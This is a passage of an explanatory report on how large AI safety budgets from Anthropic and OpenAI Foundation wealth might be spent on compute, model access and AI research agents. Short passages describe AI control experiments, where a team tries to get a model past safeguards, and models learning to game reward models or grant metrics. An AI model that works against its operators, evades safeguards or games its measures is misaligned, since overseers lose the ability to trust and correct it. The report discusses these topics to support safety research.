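# Compute as a use for large AI safety budgets

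## The money coming to AI safety and what compute means

AI safety research tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their makers did not intend. Its technical side includes testing what models can do, studying how they arrive at their answers and training them to behave reliably. Its policy side deals with law, standards and institutions. A small number of philanthropists have paid for much of this work. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, the biggest funder today is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a way to give away the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

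Shares in two AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, may soon multiply that funding. The number of trained researchers will not grow as fast, so a donor with a very large sum has reason to look for other ways to turn money into research. One option is compute, the processing power used to train, study and run AI models. Anyone with money can buy it, and its advocates think it could absorb far more funding than salaries will. People disagree about whether that spending would produce safety research without matching growth in staff.

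### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The day before, it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO). The sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) in Fortune. Nearly all of the money raised went to Anthropic itself. The charitable money is instead in shares that the founders, the staff and the company have promised or set aside.

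The best-known promise is from Anthropic's seven founders, who all say they will give away 80% of their equity. The Associated Press valued this at $112 billion at the IPO price, in a story KSL published as *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Less than a month earlier, Sataua (2026) had estimated nearly $80 billion at the last private share price, in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The founders' promise is also the least certain part of the total. Canelakes notes that Anthropic, in its IPO filing, calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force, and the founders have yet to decide on timing, amounts or recipients.

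About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a second scheme, in which employees pledge shares to charity and the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each one pledged by newer staff. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion in shares at a price of $95.

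Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a new Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $74 billion on 23 November, and the board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund may matter less to safety researchers than its size suggests. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists the possible uses as large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular populations and help for workers whom AI displaces. The company also says there that its AI safety research stays in-house because it has commercial as well as public value. The fund could pay for outside safety work, but Anthropic has not promised that it will or announced a timetable for any payments.

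None of this stock turns into grants quickly. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the IPO and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must schedule each sale in advance under a written trading plan, and many must wait 60 days between signing the plan and selling. The Associated Press found that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders must wait longer, up to 365 days from 18 November 2026, though they may be able to sell some shares after about 180 days. Grants can be delayed further because many donors use donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let them give now and choose the recipients later, and no law requires these accounts to pay out a minimum each year.

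The share price also adds uncertainty. CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price* reported that the stock opened at $111.50, fell below $83 within a week and was at $112 on 1 December, about 50% above its low. Scaled with the share price, the founders' pledge was worth about $100 billion at the low and about $150 billion on 1 December. A donor planning a grant of several years from such a holding has to allow for both values.

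### The OpenAI Foundation

The second pool belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the foundation would commit $25 billion, at first to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience, meaning technical protection against the risks of AI. The foundation holds about 26% of the company. It valued its stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

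The foundation's grants so far are small compared with its assets. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on a tax filing obtained by the New York Times, adds that in the eight months to December 2026 the foundation approved $1 billion in commitments and paid out several hundred million. At that rate, it would need almost 17 years to commit $25 billion.

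Only part of the money concerns AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation runs three programmes: life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society. One of its 2026 grant rounds, described in *Supporting Communities* (2026), gave $50 million to 163 community organisations for work such as local journalism and the arts. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), joined the foundation's board. His appointment gives AI safety an expert advocate on the board but does not set a budget for it.

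Nobody can yet say what share of either fortune will reach AI safety, but there are reasons to expect a good deal. Transformer traces many links between Anthropic's staff and effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good per dollar and has long included AI safety among its causes. It also names several advisers ready to guide such gifts, including Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded Open Philanthropy, has written that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review AI companies' safety claims from outside. But there are also strong reasons for the same donors to give to global health, extreme poverty and animal welfare. Some critics also expect people who made their money in AI to avoid funding groups that want to slow the industry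 down, which would narrow the range of safety work that gets funded.

### What the field spends and how much it can absorb

The field's funding is tiny compared with these fortunes. Pierre Chuzeville's *AI safety philanthropic capital* (2026), which describes his public model of the coming funding, puts total funding for what he calls strict AI safety at $0.22 billion in 2025. A looser estimate of about $1 billion a year also circulates. Both can be reasonable, because the total depends heavily on what is counted. A narrow count includes only grants to organisations whose main purpose is AI safety. A wide one can add the safety teams that AI companies pay for themselves, government institutes that test models, and neighbouring work on security or policy. The narrow figure is probably the better guide for a donor who wants to know how much outside researchers already have to spend.

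Money on this scale raises the problem of absorptive capacity, the amount a field can spend in a year before extra money adds little value. Grantmakers have to find and judge projects, new organisations need managers, and new researchers need supervision from experienced people, who are scarce. A field that receives ten times its usual budget in one year can spend it by paying higher salaries or funding weaker projects, but it will not get ten times the research.

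Chuzeville's model starts from the gross value of the shares, then estimates how much the owners can sell, how much of that moves into charitable vehicles, how much those vehicles pay out in a year, and what part goes to strict AI safety. In his central case, the yearly sum available rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays roughly level until 2035. He estimates that the field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion in 2028, about 13% of the money available. The unused money from 2028 to 2032 adds up to about $20 billion, which would have to wait, arrive in stages or go into building up the field. Capacity catches up with supply in 2033, and by 2035 the field could use $14.86 billion a year, more than twice what the donors would supply.

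This scenario rests on Chuzeville's assumptions. He presents it as neither a forecast nor committed capital, and invites people to challenge the inputs. The result depends mostly on two of those inputs.

One uncertain input is the share of each fortune that goes to safety. In the model, the OpenAI Foundation's pool is $221.5 billion, nearly three times the $78.3 billion held by Anthropic's founders, but the founders would give more each year, $3.68 billion against $3.17 billion. These figures imply that about 4.7% of the founders' pool and 1.4% of the foundation's would reach strict AI safety each year. Nobody has observed either rate, because neither group has yet given at this scale. The total is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. One more percentage point of founder ownership in Anthropic would add about $326 million a year, more than the whole field received in 2025.

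The estimate of $20 billion in idle money also depends on how fast the field can grow. Its absorptive capacity would have to rise by nearly 50% a year for seven years to get from $0.92 billion in 2028 to $14.86 billion in 2035. If capacity rose by 25% a year instead, the field could not use $6.84 billion until about 2037, and the idle money would be considerably more than $20 billion.

Events since July have mostly increased the amount of money expected. The founders' pledge is worth more at the IPO price than the pool Chuzeville assumed. His main result also leaves out gifts from Anthropic's employees. TechCrunch puts their pledges and matching shares at about $76 billion in total. The lock-up on most employees' shares ends in the first half of 2027, so some money could arrive before the jump he expects in 2028. None of this changes how much money the field can use. Chuzeville adjusts that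 figure for talent, so it depends on how many capable people there are. Compute matters to donors because it might let the field use more money without waiting for more people.

### What compute means

Researchers do most AI work on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. People price GPU time in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. A cluster is a group of GPUs wired together so they can share a large job. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs that is available all year offers 8.76 million GPU-hours. If researchers' jobs fill 4.38 million of them, the cluster's utilisation, the share of available hours that goes to jobs, is 50%, and the owner still pays for the idle hours.

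The AI models discussed here consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. Training adjusts the weights by running huge amounts of data through the model. Inference means running the finished model to produce output, such as an answer or code. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that changes a finished model's behaviour. Safety researchers need all three. A team might fine-tune a model to hide a harmful behaviour and then check whether a proposed test detects it, or run an existing model on thousands of questions to measure how often it lies.

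Researchers' options also depend on who holds a model's weights. The company that makes a closed model, such as Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, keeps the weights, and outsiders usually send requests through an API, a paid interface that returns the model's output. Some companies grant a few outsiders deep access, which can include fine-tuning, the model's raw reasoning text, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) or the weights themselves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own chips and study its insides, though the developer may keep the training data and code secret. Developers of fully open models also release the training data and code, along with checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so that others can trace how a behaviour arose.

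An AI research agent is an AI system that proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments and reports results with little human help. An agent-hour is one agent working for one hour. The main cost of an agent is inference, plus any GPU time its experiments use. People therefore count agent labour as compute spending, even though it looks more like hiring.

A donor who wants to put money into compute can buy five different things:

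| Purchase | What the money pays for | What researchers get | What they still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned hardware | GPUs, a site, power, cooling and operating staff | A cluster under the field's own control for several years | Engineers to run it and enough jobs to fill it |
| Rented GPUs | GPU-hours on someone else's machines | Chips on which they can run their own code and any open-weight model | Skill in setting up and managing large jobs |
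| Cloud credits | A prepaid balance with one cloud provider | That provider's chips, storage and other services | Projects that suit the provider's terms and deadlines |
| Model access | API fees, or a deep-access agreement | Output from a closed model, and sometimes a view of its insides | The developer's consent |
| Agent labour | Inference and experiments for AI research agents | Code, experimental results and draft reports | People to choose the tasks and check the work |

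Nearly all of these purchases make existing researchers more productive, so their value depends on how many researchers are short of them. The exception is agent labour, which its advocates propose as a partial replacement for researchers.

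## The view that human researchers should get far more compute

Some people think the researchers already in the field should get many times more compute. They argue that safety researchers outside the AI companies have adapted to small budgets and now plan small experiments, and that they would do better research with far more compute.

### What insiders and outsiders report

In November 2025 the pseudonymous writer GradientDissenter posted a list of ways to spend very large sums on AI safety, including compute for researchers. The safety researchers GradientDissenter knows outside the AI companies do not seem to feel very short of compute day to day, while those inside say they get a lot of value from having huge amounts of it. GradientDissenter infers that the outside researchers are probably not imaginative enough about what they could do with more, and guesses, "very roughly", that compute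 for researchers could absorb about $100 million a year.

At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, $100 million buys 50 million GPU-hours, or about 5,700 GPUs running continuously for a year. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*, which gives safety researchers free computing time, has 80 GPUs of an older type. But $100 million is only about 1.5% of the $6.84 billion that donors would supply in 2028 under Chuzeville's model, so if GradientDissenter's guess is right, buying compute for human researchers is worth doing but leaves donors with nearly all of that money still to spend.

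The guess is about how much compute these researchers could use well, and they could easily use more if they used it badly. A researcher who kept 2,000 GPUs busy all year would spend about $35 million at the same price, so three such researchers would use up the whole budget. GradientDissenter offers the list as a grab-bag of ideas for when the better opportunities have run out, and does not recommend anything on it to donors today.

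### What they could do with it

GradientDissenter does not say which experiments the outsiders have failed to imagine. *The Sweet Lesson*, a post on an AI safety forum, comes closer to an answer. Its title plays on the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that general methods that exploit growing computing power tend to beat methods built on human insight. *The Sweet Lesson* argues that safety methods should likewise improve as they are given more compute.

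One example is interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. Researchers train a second, simpler network to break a model's activations up into "features", patterns that often match a recognisable idea. Anthropic's interpretability team did this with Claude 3 Sonnet and thought they had probably found only a tiny fraction of the model's features. They wrote that finding them all would take much more compute than the company had used to train the model. An outside team could have the same problem with a large open-weight model.

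Another example is AI control, which tries to limit the harm a model can do even if it is working against its operators. One team designs safeguards and another tries to get a model past them, and the longer they do this, the better they can estimate how often a real attempt would succeed. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, in the hope that longer arguments make lies easier to catch. Developers often train a model against a reward model, which scores its answers, and after a while the model learns to raise its score without giving better answers. A commenter on the post cites an experiment in which a larger reward model reduced this gap between score and quality.

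More compute helps only if the method converges on the right answer. A debate that rewards persuasive falsehoods will produce more confident mistakes if it runs longer. *The Sweet Lesson* leaves theorists to work out what each procedure converges to with unlimited resources, which takes little compute.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on AI companies to estimate how easily compute can substitute for researchers. It estimates the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is well above 1, chips can replace some labour, and extra chips remain useful. If it is near zero, the company needs chips and researchers in fixed proportions, and chips beyond that proportion add almost nothing.

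The estimate is 2.58 when compute means raw processing power. When it means the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest models, the estimate is −0.10, which is effectively zero. Both versions assume all researchers are equally good. Companies also choose staff and chips together as they grow, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

Either result supports giving more compute to a group that has very little. Once outsiders are as well equipped as a company team, a donor can usefully keep adding compute if compute and people are substitutes, but if they are complements, the number of researchers limits how much more is worth buying. Safety teams that work on small models are probably closer to the first case, and those that need to test their methods at commercial scale are probably closer to the second.

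### Just Compute

By June 2025, Tyler John, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as tylermjohn, had proposed a much larger version of the idea, called *Just Compute*. A US charity of that name would buy cutting-edge chips and share them among academics and nonprofits doing research for public benefit. Researchers would apply for time on the cluster, and the founder would try to raise billions of dollars. John makes three claims for the proposal.

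The first is that the charity would support useful research and let good researchers work on AI for the public benefit without joining a company that builds the largest models. There are plenty of such people. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. It also reports that building a frontier model in 2025 required more than 100,000 GPUs and a team of expensive engineers. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that". A cluster that cost hundreds of millions would let academics run far larger experiments than they can now, but would still leave them well short of the frontier.

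John also expects the charity to attract many kinds of donor, because it would serve AI safety, AI ethics and AI for science. Donors could earmark gifts for their preferred field, perhaps with a fixed portion going wherever the charity saw the greatest need. For a donor who cares only about safety, the drawback is that an earmarked gift just frees general funds for other fields if the charity would have spent those funds on safety anyway. The charity's breadth also explains why John speaks of billions while GradientDissenter guesses $100 million a year, since safety researchers would be only some of the users.

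His last claim is that the charity would slow the leading developers, because every chip it bought would be unavailable to them. It is doubtful that purchases on this scale would slow anyone, and the effect depends on how chip makers respond to extra demand. The claim is also in tension with his others, because an idle chip owned by the charity takes as much from developers as one in use. A charity that mainly wanted to slow them would have little reason to care how well researchers used its cluster.

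### Compute or cash

The first person to reply to John asked why anyone should combine buying chips, running a data centre and judging grant applications, and why applicants should want credits on the charity's own machines instead of dollars, which they could spend on any cloud or on something they needed more than compute. Researchers usually cannot turn compute credits into a salary.

John conceded much of this. He wrote that running a data centre probably made no sense because the overhead was likely far too high. He had leaned towards it because he wanted a reliable supply and wanted to take chips from the big developers, whereas he thought renting would mostly push out other cloud customers. A charity that rents its GPUs therefore loses much of its claim to be slowing anyone down. He did not concede the point about cash. He was not worried that academics might prefer to spend the money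 on other things, and he defended compute as a specialism that is efficient to administer and easy to explain to donors. Another commenter suggested that owning chips would pay off if GPU-hours became much more expensive, which is more an argument about investment than about research grants.

Another reply said that donors would rather fund their favourite research than a mixture. Someone answered that most major donors have neither the time nor the expertise to judge projects and would rather delegate it. This seems right for donors in general, but less so for Anthropic's employees. Many of them know the research well and have advisers, though they may lack someone to handle the chips.

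There are two better reasons for giving compute, and John gives only one of them. The first, which his worry about reliable supply suggests, is that cash does not always buy chips when they are scarce. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, a Romanian account of a Politico story from October 2026, reports that smaller laboratories struggle to get capacity because big providers often prefer long contracts with the largest AI companies. The story concerns National Compute, a new company that pools capacity from several providers and plans to give $100 million in credits to a US government science programme. A charity could reserve capacity for hundreds of small teams that could not reserve it alone, without owning any machines.

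The other reason follows from GradientDissenter's diagnosis. If outsiders underrate compute because they have never had much of it, they will spend a cash grant on other things and never learn how useful compute would have been. Giving them compute that they can't exchange for anything else would push them to try it. But this works only if the donor understands researchers' needs better than the researchers do. If the donor is wrong, the chips will sit idle or run experiments that nobody wanted very much.

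In practice, funders give both money and compute. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme lets applicants ask for money, office space or compute, in any combination. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, announced in October 2026 that it would give compute worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, half of GradientDissenter's guess, from one company for one country. The gift somewhat supports John's view that compute is easy to raise, although a chip maker has its own reasons to give compute, and its gift is weak evidence about how easily compute can be raised from donors who hold shares or cash.

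### Why insiders might value compute more

GradientDissenter bases this inference on informal reports from people the writer knows. Even if the reports are accurate, a lack of imagination is only one possible explanation.

Researchers in a company also do not pay for GPU-hours out of a grant that could have hired a colleague, so they can run experiments that have only a small chance of teaching them something. Their enthusiasm shows that abundant compute is useful, but not that it is worth the price to a donor who could buy something else. However, modest amounts of compute cost little compared with a researcher's time. In the forum thread *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut*, one commenter doubts that $10,000 of compute would make any otherwise worthwhile project not worth doing, while another would put very little extra charitable money into such experiments.

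Insiders also do different work. A contributor to *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* describes staff who turn safety research into changes to a commercial model. They have to reduce harmful output without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and nobody outside can study that work. Better equipment has also drawn some researchers to the companies. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a researcher about to join a company's safety team lists access to advanced models, compute and infrastructure among the attractions. If people whose ideas need a lot of compute tend to leave for the companies, those who stay outside will naturally say they have enough, even if the shortage does great harm to the field as a whole. This pattern would also help John's case, because a large supply of compute outside the companies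 might keep some of those people from leaving.

GradientDissenter accepts that money is only part of the answer. Large experiments are fiddly and slow to run, and they need software and agreements with providers that outsiders often lack. Commenters on *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* disagree about how much company software helps. One, who works at a company, says it makes bigger experiments possible but is tiresome to use, and that avoiding it is often the most productive approach. Another replies that generous compute per researcher also lets people run many more small experiments. Both think the companies' compute speeds up research, and both also credit their colleagues, who know things that nobody has published. These comments support GradientDissenter's view that chips are valuable, but they also suggest that chips alone would not give outsiders what insiders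 have. A donor can pay a small team of engineers to run a shared system for many researchers, but would find it much harder to provide colleagues with that unpublished knowledge.

Model access may matter more than compute. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, worked at Anthropic with an employee's level of access without joining the company. He wrote that some safety research benefits from kinds of model access that AI companies do not offer to outsiders. More GPUs cannot replace that access, because the companies do not sell their models.

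People who test new models before release face both shortages. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that larger tests are becoming too expensive because they use so much compute. Testers also often share a single API connection with a cap on requests, and some have only days to finish. More money would help with the expense, but not with the caps or deadlines. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, told Axios that the high costs and short deadlines both result from companies being free to decide who gets access to their models.

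An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. A donor could promise a few outside groups abundant compute for several years, with engineers to help them use it, and see whether they start different projects or run their old ones at a larger scale. The promise would have to last for years because a group that expects its credits to run out in six months will not redesign its research around them. NVIDIA's British programme is the right length and might work for this, although the company has not yet settled which providers will supply the compute or on what terms.

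## The view that money should buy the labour of AI agents

Donors could spend far more than GradientDissenter's $100 million a year if AI agents did much of the work, because nobody has to recruit or train an agent. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wants funders to start buying this labour now, through grants that grow as results come in. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI safety and philanthropy, thinks the biggest opportunity may come later, and he is unsure how much donors could usefully spend on it.

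### Hobbhahn's staged grants

Hobbhahn makes his proposal in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*. He thinks very capable AI may be only a few years away, so funders should aim to spend between $1 billion and $50 billion a year on AI safety over the next two or three years. He wants them to keep paying for better salaries and faster-growing organisations, but he does not expect that to use enough money in time. He would add grants for pipelines, which are repeatable processes in which AI systems do most of the work, such as writing thousands of tests for a model and sorting the results. His example grant has three stages:

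| Stage | Pipeline | Staff, overhead and team growth | Total | Share not spent on the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the pipeline scales | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million | 40% |
| Scale it up | $10 million | $4 million | $14 million | 29% |
| Run it at large scale | $100 million | $8 million | $108 million | 7% |

Spending on people doubles at each stage, while spending on the pipeline roughly triples and then rises tenfold. A grant like this can therefore use much more money with relatively few more staff. Spending all of the $6.84 billion in Chuzeville's model for 2028 on third-stage grants would take about 63 of them. Their staff and overhead would cost about $500 million, more than half of what Chuzeville thinks the whole field could responsibly use that year.

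The 7% is also an assumption. If the ratio of staff costs to pipeline costs stayed the same as in the first stage, a $100 million pipeline would need about $67 million for people, not $8 million. Which figure is closer depends mostly on how much of the agents' output people have to check.

### The scaling condition

Before the first stage, the funder and the organisation agree on what Hobbhahn calls a scaling condition, the evidence that would justify a larger grant. By default this is a plot of a safety measure against money spent on the pipeline. Hobbhahn's example of a measure is the number of distinct, badly misaligned features that interpretability tools find in a model and that a human expert would judge serious. If the curve rises convincingly, the funder quickly pays for the second stage. The condition for the third stage might be four more points on the curve with little or no sign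 of diminishing returns, and that stage could follow within months.

The plot lets a funder commit large sums without having to judge a team's reputation or wait for a final report. It also makes failure cheap, since 20 first-stage grants cost less than one third-stage grant. Recipients would have to publish their methods in enough detail to benefit the public, and they could then help AI companies adopt them. If returns still had not diminished, Hobbhahn would consider going to $1 billion. He wants funders to advertise this, because few people would think to ask for so much, and because those best able to run such a project have other good options.

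Hobbhahn is most confident about AI control and monitoring, in which one system watches another for harmful behaviour. Researchers can produce training data in bulk by inserting artificial failures into records of real AI use, and agents can play both the attacking and the defending team. Progress on most of these problems can be scored, which suits current coding agents. Apollo works on monitoring and is building a product around it, so he knows the area well but also has an interest in seeing it funded.

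Another area is automated auditing, in which agents look for situations that make a model misbehave. Existing tools produce scenarios that are too unrealistic and too similar, and Hobbhahn thinks more agents working for longer could fix both problems. One version would also give the auditors access to the model's internal features. He finds it harder to scale tests of how a model tends to behave when nobody is trying to provoke it, because the agents have no simple measure of whether a test is realistic.

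Hobbhahn's most ambitious area is conceptual research, working out what the problems are and how to solve them. He finds current models much worse at this than at coding and expects many of these grants to fail early. Progress could also help AI companies build more capable systems, so he would want recipients to publish with care and be ready to stop. His related post, *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, distinguishes "pipeline automation", which automates a process that people designed, from "research automation", which includes coming up with the ideas. Most of his examples for the large grants are pipeline automation, so people would still decide what was worth doing.

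### What if the measure is wrong?

A measure often stops being useful once people aim at it, and Hobbhahn accepts that this could happen to his grants. He suggests looking for measures that are harder to game. If every measure ends up gamed, he says, funders will have learned that they should probably stop that programme.

This answer works only if somebody notices when a pipeline has learned to game its measure. Such a pipeline will also produce a curve that keeps rising, so it could pass the test for the next grant. A funder could reduce this risk by keeping a second measure hidden from the agents, or by paying a separate team to attack the result before releasing the $100 million.

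The replies to Hobbhahn raise a different problem, that even an honest measure may be a poor guide to safety. One commenter is unsure what a "misaligned feature" would be, since a well-behaved model also needs internal patterns for recognising bad behaviour. The commenter also argues that $100 million is a large part of the money available for reducing catastrophic risks from AI, so success on the measure would have to remove a good part of the risk to justify the spending. That was a strong objection when the field was small. One third-stage grant would have been about half of Chuzeville's strict total for 2025, but it would be a very small part of what he projects for 2028. Another commenter expects the grants to produce isolated teams, each trying to raise its own score, and would prefer more open collaboration.

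Funders have moved partway towards Hobbhahn's proposal. In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Open Thread 451* that Coefficient Giving was launching Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to build an organisation and more in exceptional cases. Hobbhahn's first two stages would fit within those limits. But the call covers technical safety and its infrastructure in general, and it ties its stages to an organisation's growth, whereas Hobbhahn ties his to a measured return on compute. His third stage would still be unusually large, at three times the size of Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research, which Stan (2026) puts at $36 million in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

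### Stein-Perlman's unlimited outlet

Before Anthropic's IPO, Stein-Perlman estimated that almost $100 billion was available for AI safety philanthropy, mostly from Anthropic. He says another person whose judgement he respects would put it at $40 billion. He estimates that safety nonprofits use about $1 billion a year. He thinks donors have already funded the best projects, that the remaining ones are several times worse than the average, and that doubling the spending would roughly halve the value of the next dollar. He concludes that there is about 30 times more money than safety organisations can use.

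That ratio depends partly on the stock market. Stein-Perlman estimates that paying out $1 billion a year for eight years costs only about $2 billion today, because the unspent money grows. This implies returns of roughly 50% a year or more. Even with no growth, the eight years would cost $8 billion, so $100 billion would be about 12 times what the organisations need, and the lower estimate of $40 billion would be five times.

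He names two uses that might absorb nearly unlimited sums. One is buying AI inference for safety work during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, says such a period could fit a century of technological progress into a few years. The other is buying control of distant galaxies afterwards, if property rights survive and money can buy them. He thinks buying galaxies is a worse use of money than AI safety philanthropy is today.

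Stein-Perlman is also very uncertain whether donors could spend $10 billion or more, in today's money, effectively on AI labour, even if it turns out to matter a lot. He had expected to find several decent ways to spend very large sums but knows of few promising proposals. Hobbhahn's figures give one reason for doubt. Spending $10 billion during a one-year explosion would take about 93 grants of his largest size, and someone would need to have tested most of those pipelines beforehand. Stein-Perlman advises spending more now.

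### Spend now or hold the shares

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, has made the fullest case for waiting. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast with his colleague Tom Davidson, he argues that donors should give out most philanthropic money during the explosion. He says a donor who takes advanced AI seriously could plausibly expect investments to grow tenfold to a hundredfold, and that AI able to fully replace human workers would remove the hiring problem that makes organisations slow to grow. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), an episode from October, returns to the idea of buying AI labour during the explosion and adds that wealthy donors should consider handing much of their giving to others.

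Carol N, a forum writer who had seen a draft of MacAskill's work, objects to it in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. The draft suggests that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and Carol N would give 30% to 50%. A donor with $10 billion would give $500 million under the draft's suggestion and at least $3 billion under Carol N's.

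Carol N assumes that a donor's impact depends on their share of all philanthropic funding. A gift of $1 billion might be half of this year's total. If the donor waits until it has grown tenfold, other donors' AI stock will have grown tenfold too, and $10 billion will be about 1% of that year's $1 trillion total. Stein-Perlman's estimate that doubling the spending halves the value of the next dollar leads to the same rule. By this rule, saving is better only if a donor's money grows faster than everyone else's spending, which is unlikely when most donors hold stock in the same few companies. Transformer reports that Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats, reasoned similarly about his own donations before the Anthropic money arrived. On Chuzeville's figures, a $100 million gift would be about a quarter of the 2027 supply but a very small share a year later.

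But the rule describes organisations made up of people. If donors can keep adding agents without the results getting worse, a dollar's value depends on how much useful work it buys, not on how much others spend. Suppose a donor's holding grows by a factor R while the price of an agent-hour rises by a factor P, and each hour becomes Q times as useful. By waiting, the donor can buy R × Q ÷ P times as much work. If R is 10, Q is 3 and P is 2, that is 15 times as much. If the price rises thirtyfold instead, the donor gains nothing by waiting.

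Hobbhahn's plots could therefore help settle the timing question, though they may not support the answer he favours. A curve that flattened early would suggest that agent labour behaves like other safety spending and that early money is worth most. A curve that stayed linear up to $100 million would strengthen the case for holding the rest until agents improve, unless the results were needed sooner.

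MacAskill leaves room for some early spending. He thinks the best gifts now are often those that let donors give more, and more effectively, during the explosion, and Hobbhahn's first-stage grants fit that description. He also worries that philanthropy may depend on lessons that people can learn only one after another in the real world, which AI labour would not speed up. Carol N adds that organisations need time to find out what works and earn trust, and that handing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems to solve alignment looks much like letting AI take over. A commenter on *Contra MacAskill* quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, as saying that anyone who expects an explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible.

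Holding shares is also risky. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted said that Claude's estimate was 10% and that their own would be higher. A 10% chance of losing 80% is an expected loss of 8%, which is small beside a possible tenfold gain. But most safety funders would lose money at the same time. Another of Chen's commenters suggests this may not matter much, because safety funding is worth less in a world where AI has stalled. That is reassuring if the technology disappoints, but Chen also mentions that the government might shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival, in which case a donor could lose the money while AI progress continued.

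### If inference is scarce

Waiting to buy inference works only if someone will sell it later. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander expects a worldwide compute shortage in about 2028, the year the supply of safety money jumps in Chuzeville's model. During an intelligence explosion, AI companies would also want as much compute as possible for their own research. Shares in those companies partly protect a donor against higher prices, because a shortage that makes inference expensive should also raise the companies' profits, but they offer no protection if the companies stop selling inference.

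Governments can also cut off access to a model. In *AI #175*, Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic's Fable model came back in July 2026 after a few weeks offline. He thinks the episode set a precedent for the US government to order a model taken down at 90 minutes' notice. A safety group that had saved for years to buy a particular model's labour could lose access to it within hours, however much it was willing to pay.

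A donor could try to avoid the shortage by contracting now for compute in, say, 2029. A contract for GPU-hours would guarantee chips, and researchers could use them to run the best open-weight model available. They probably couldn't run the strongest models, which companies are likely to keep closed. A contract with an AI company could promise inference from its best model, but the company would probably want that capacity back during an intelligence explosion, and a government order could override the contract. Either contract would fix a price in advance, which helps if compute becomes scarce but wastes money if better chips and software make it cheap.

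Small safety groups would probably have to sign the contracts through a shared fund, which could ask for the right to resell unused hours. The fund would still need pipelines worth running, so the contracts make more sense alongside Hobbhahn's early grants than instead of them.

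## The view that people and ideas are the limit

A donor who buys GPU-hours still needs someone to design a pipeline worth running and someone else to judge the results. Sceptics of compute spending think the field is short of these people. Some also doubt that more experiments would help, because they see the hardest problems in alignment as conceptual. Others worry that researchers use compute with less thought than they would give to hiring a colleague.

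### Founders, mentors and grantmakers

Several years before Anthropic's IPO, people were already complaining that money is hard to turn into AI safety research. They argued at first that an organisation can grow only as fast as its experienced people can take on newcomers. Grantmakers prefer founders they already trust, and most founders earn that trust by working for some years at an existing organisation. A donor who tries to rush either process will mostly reward applicants who are good at impressing donors, because there is not yet agreement on what good alignment research looks like.

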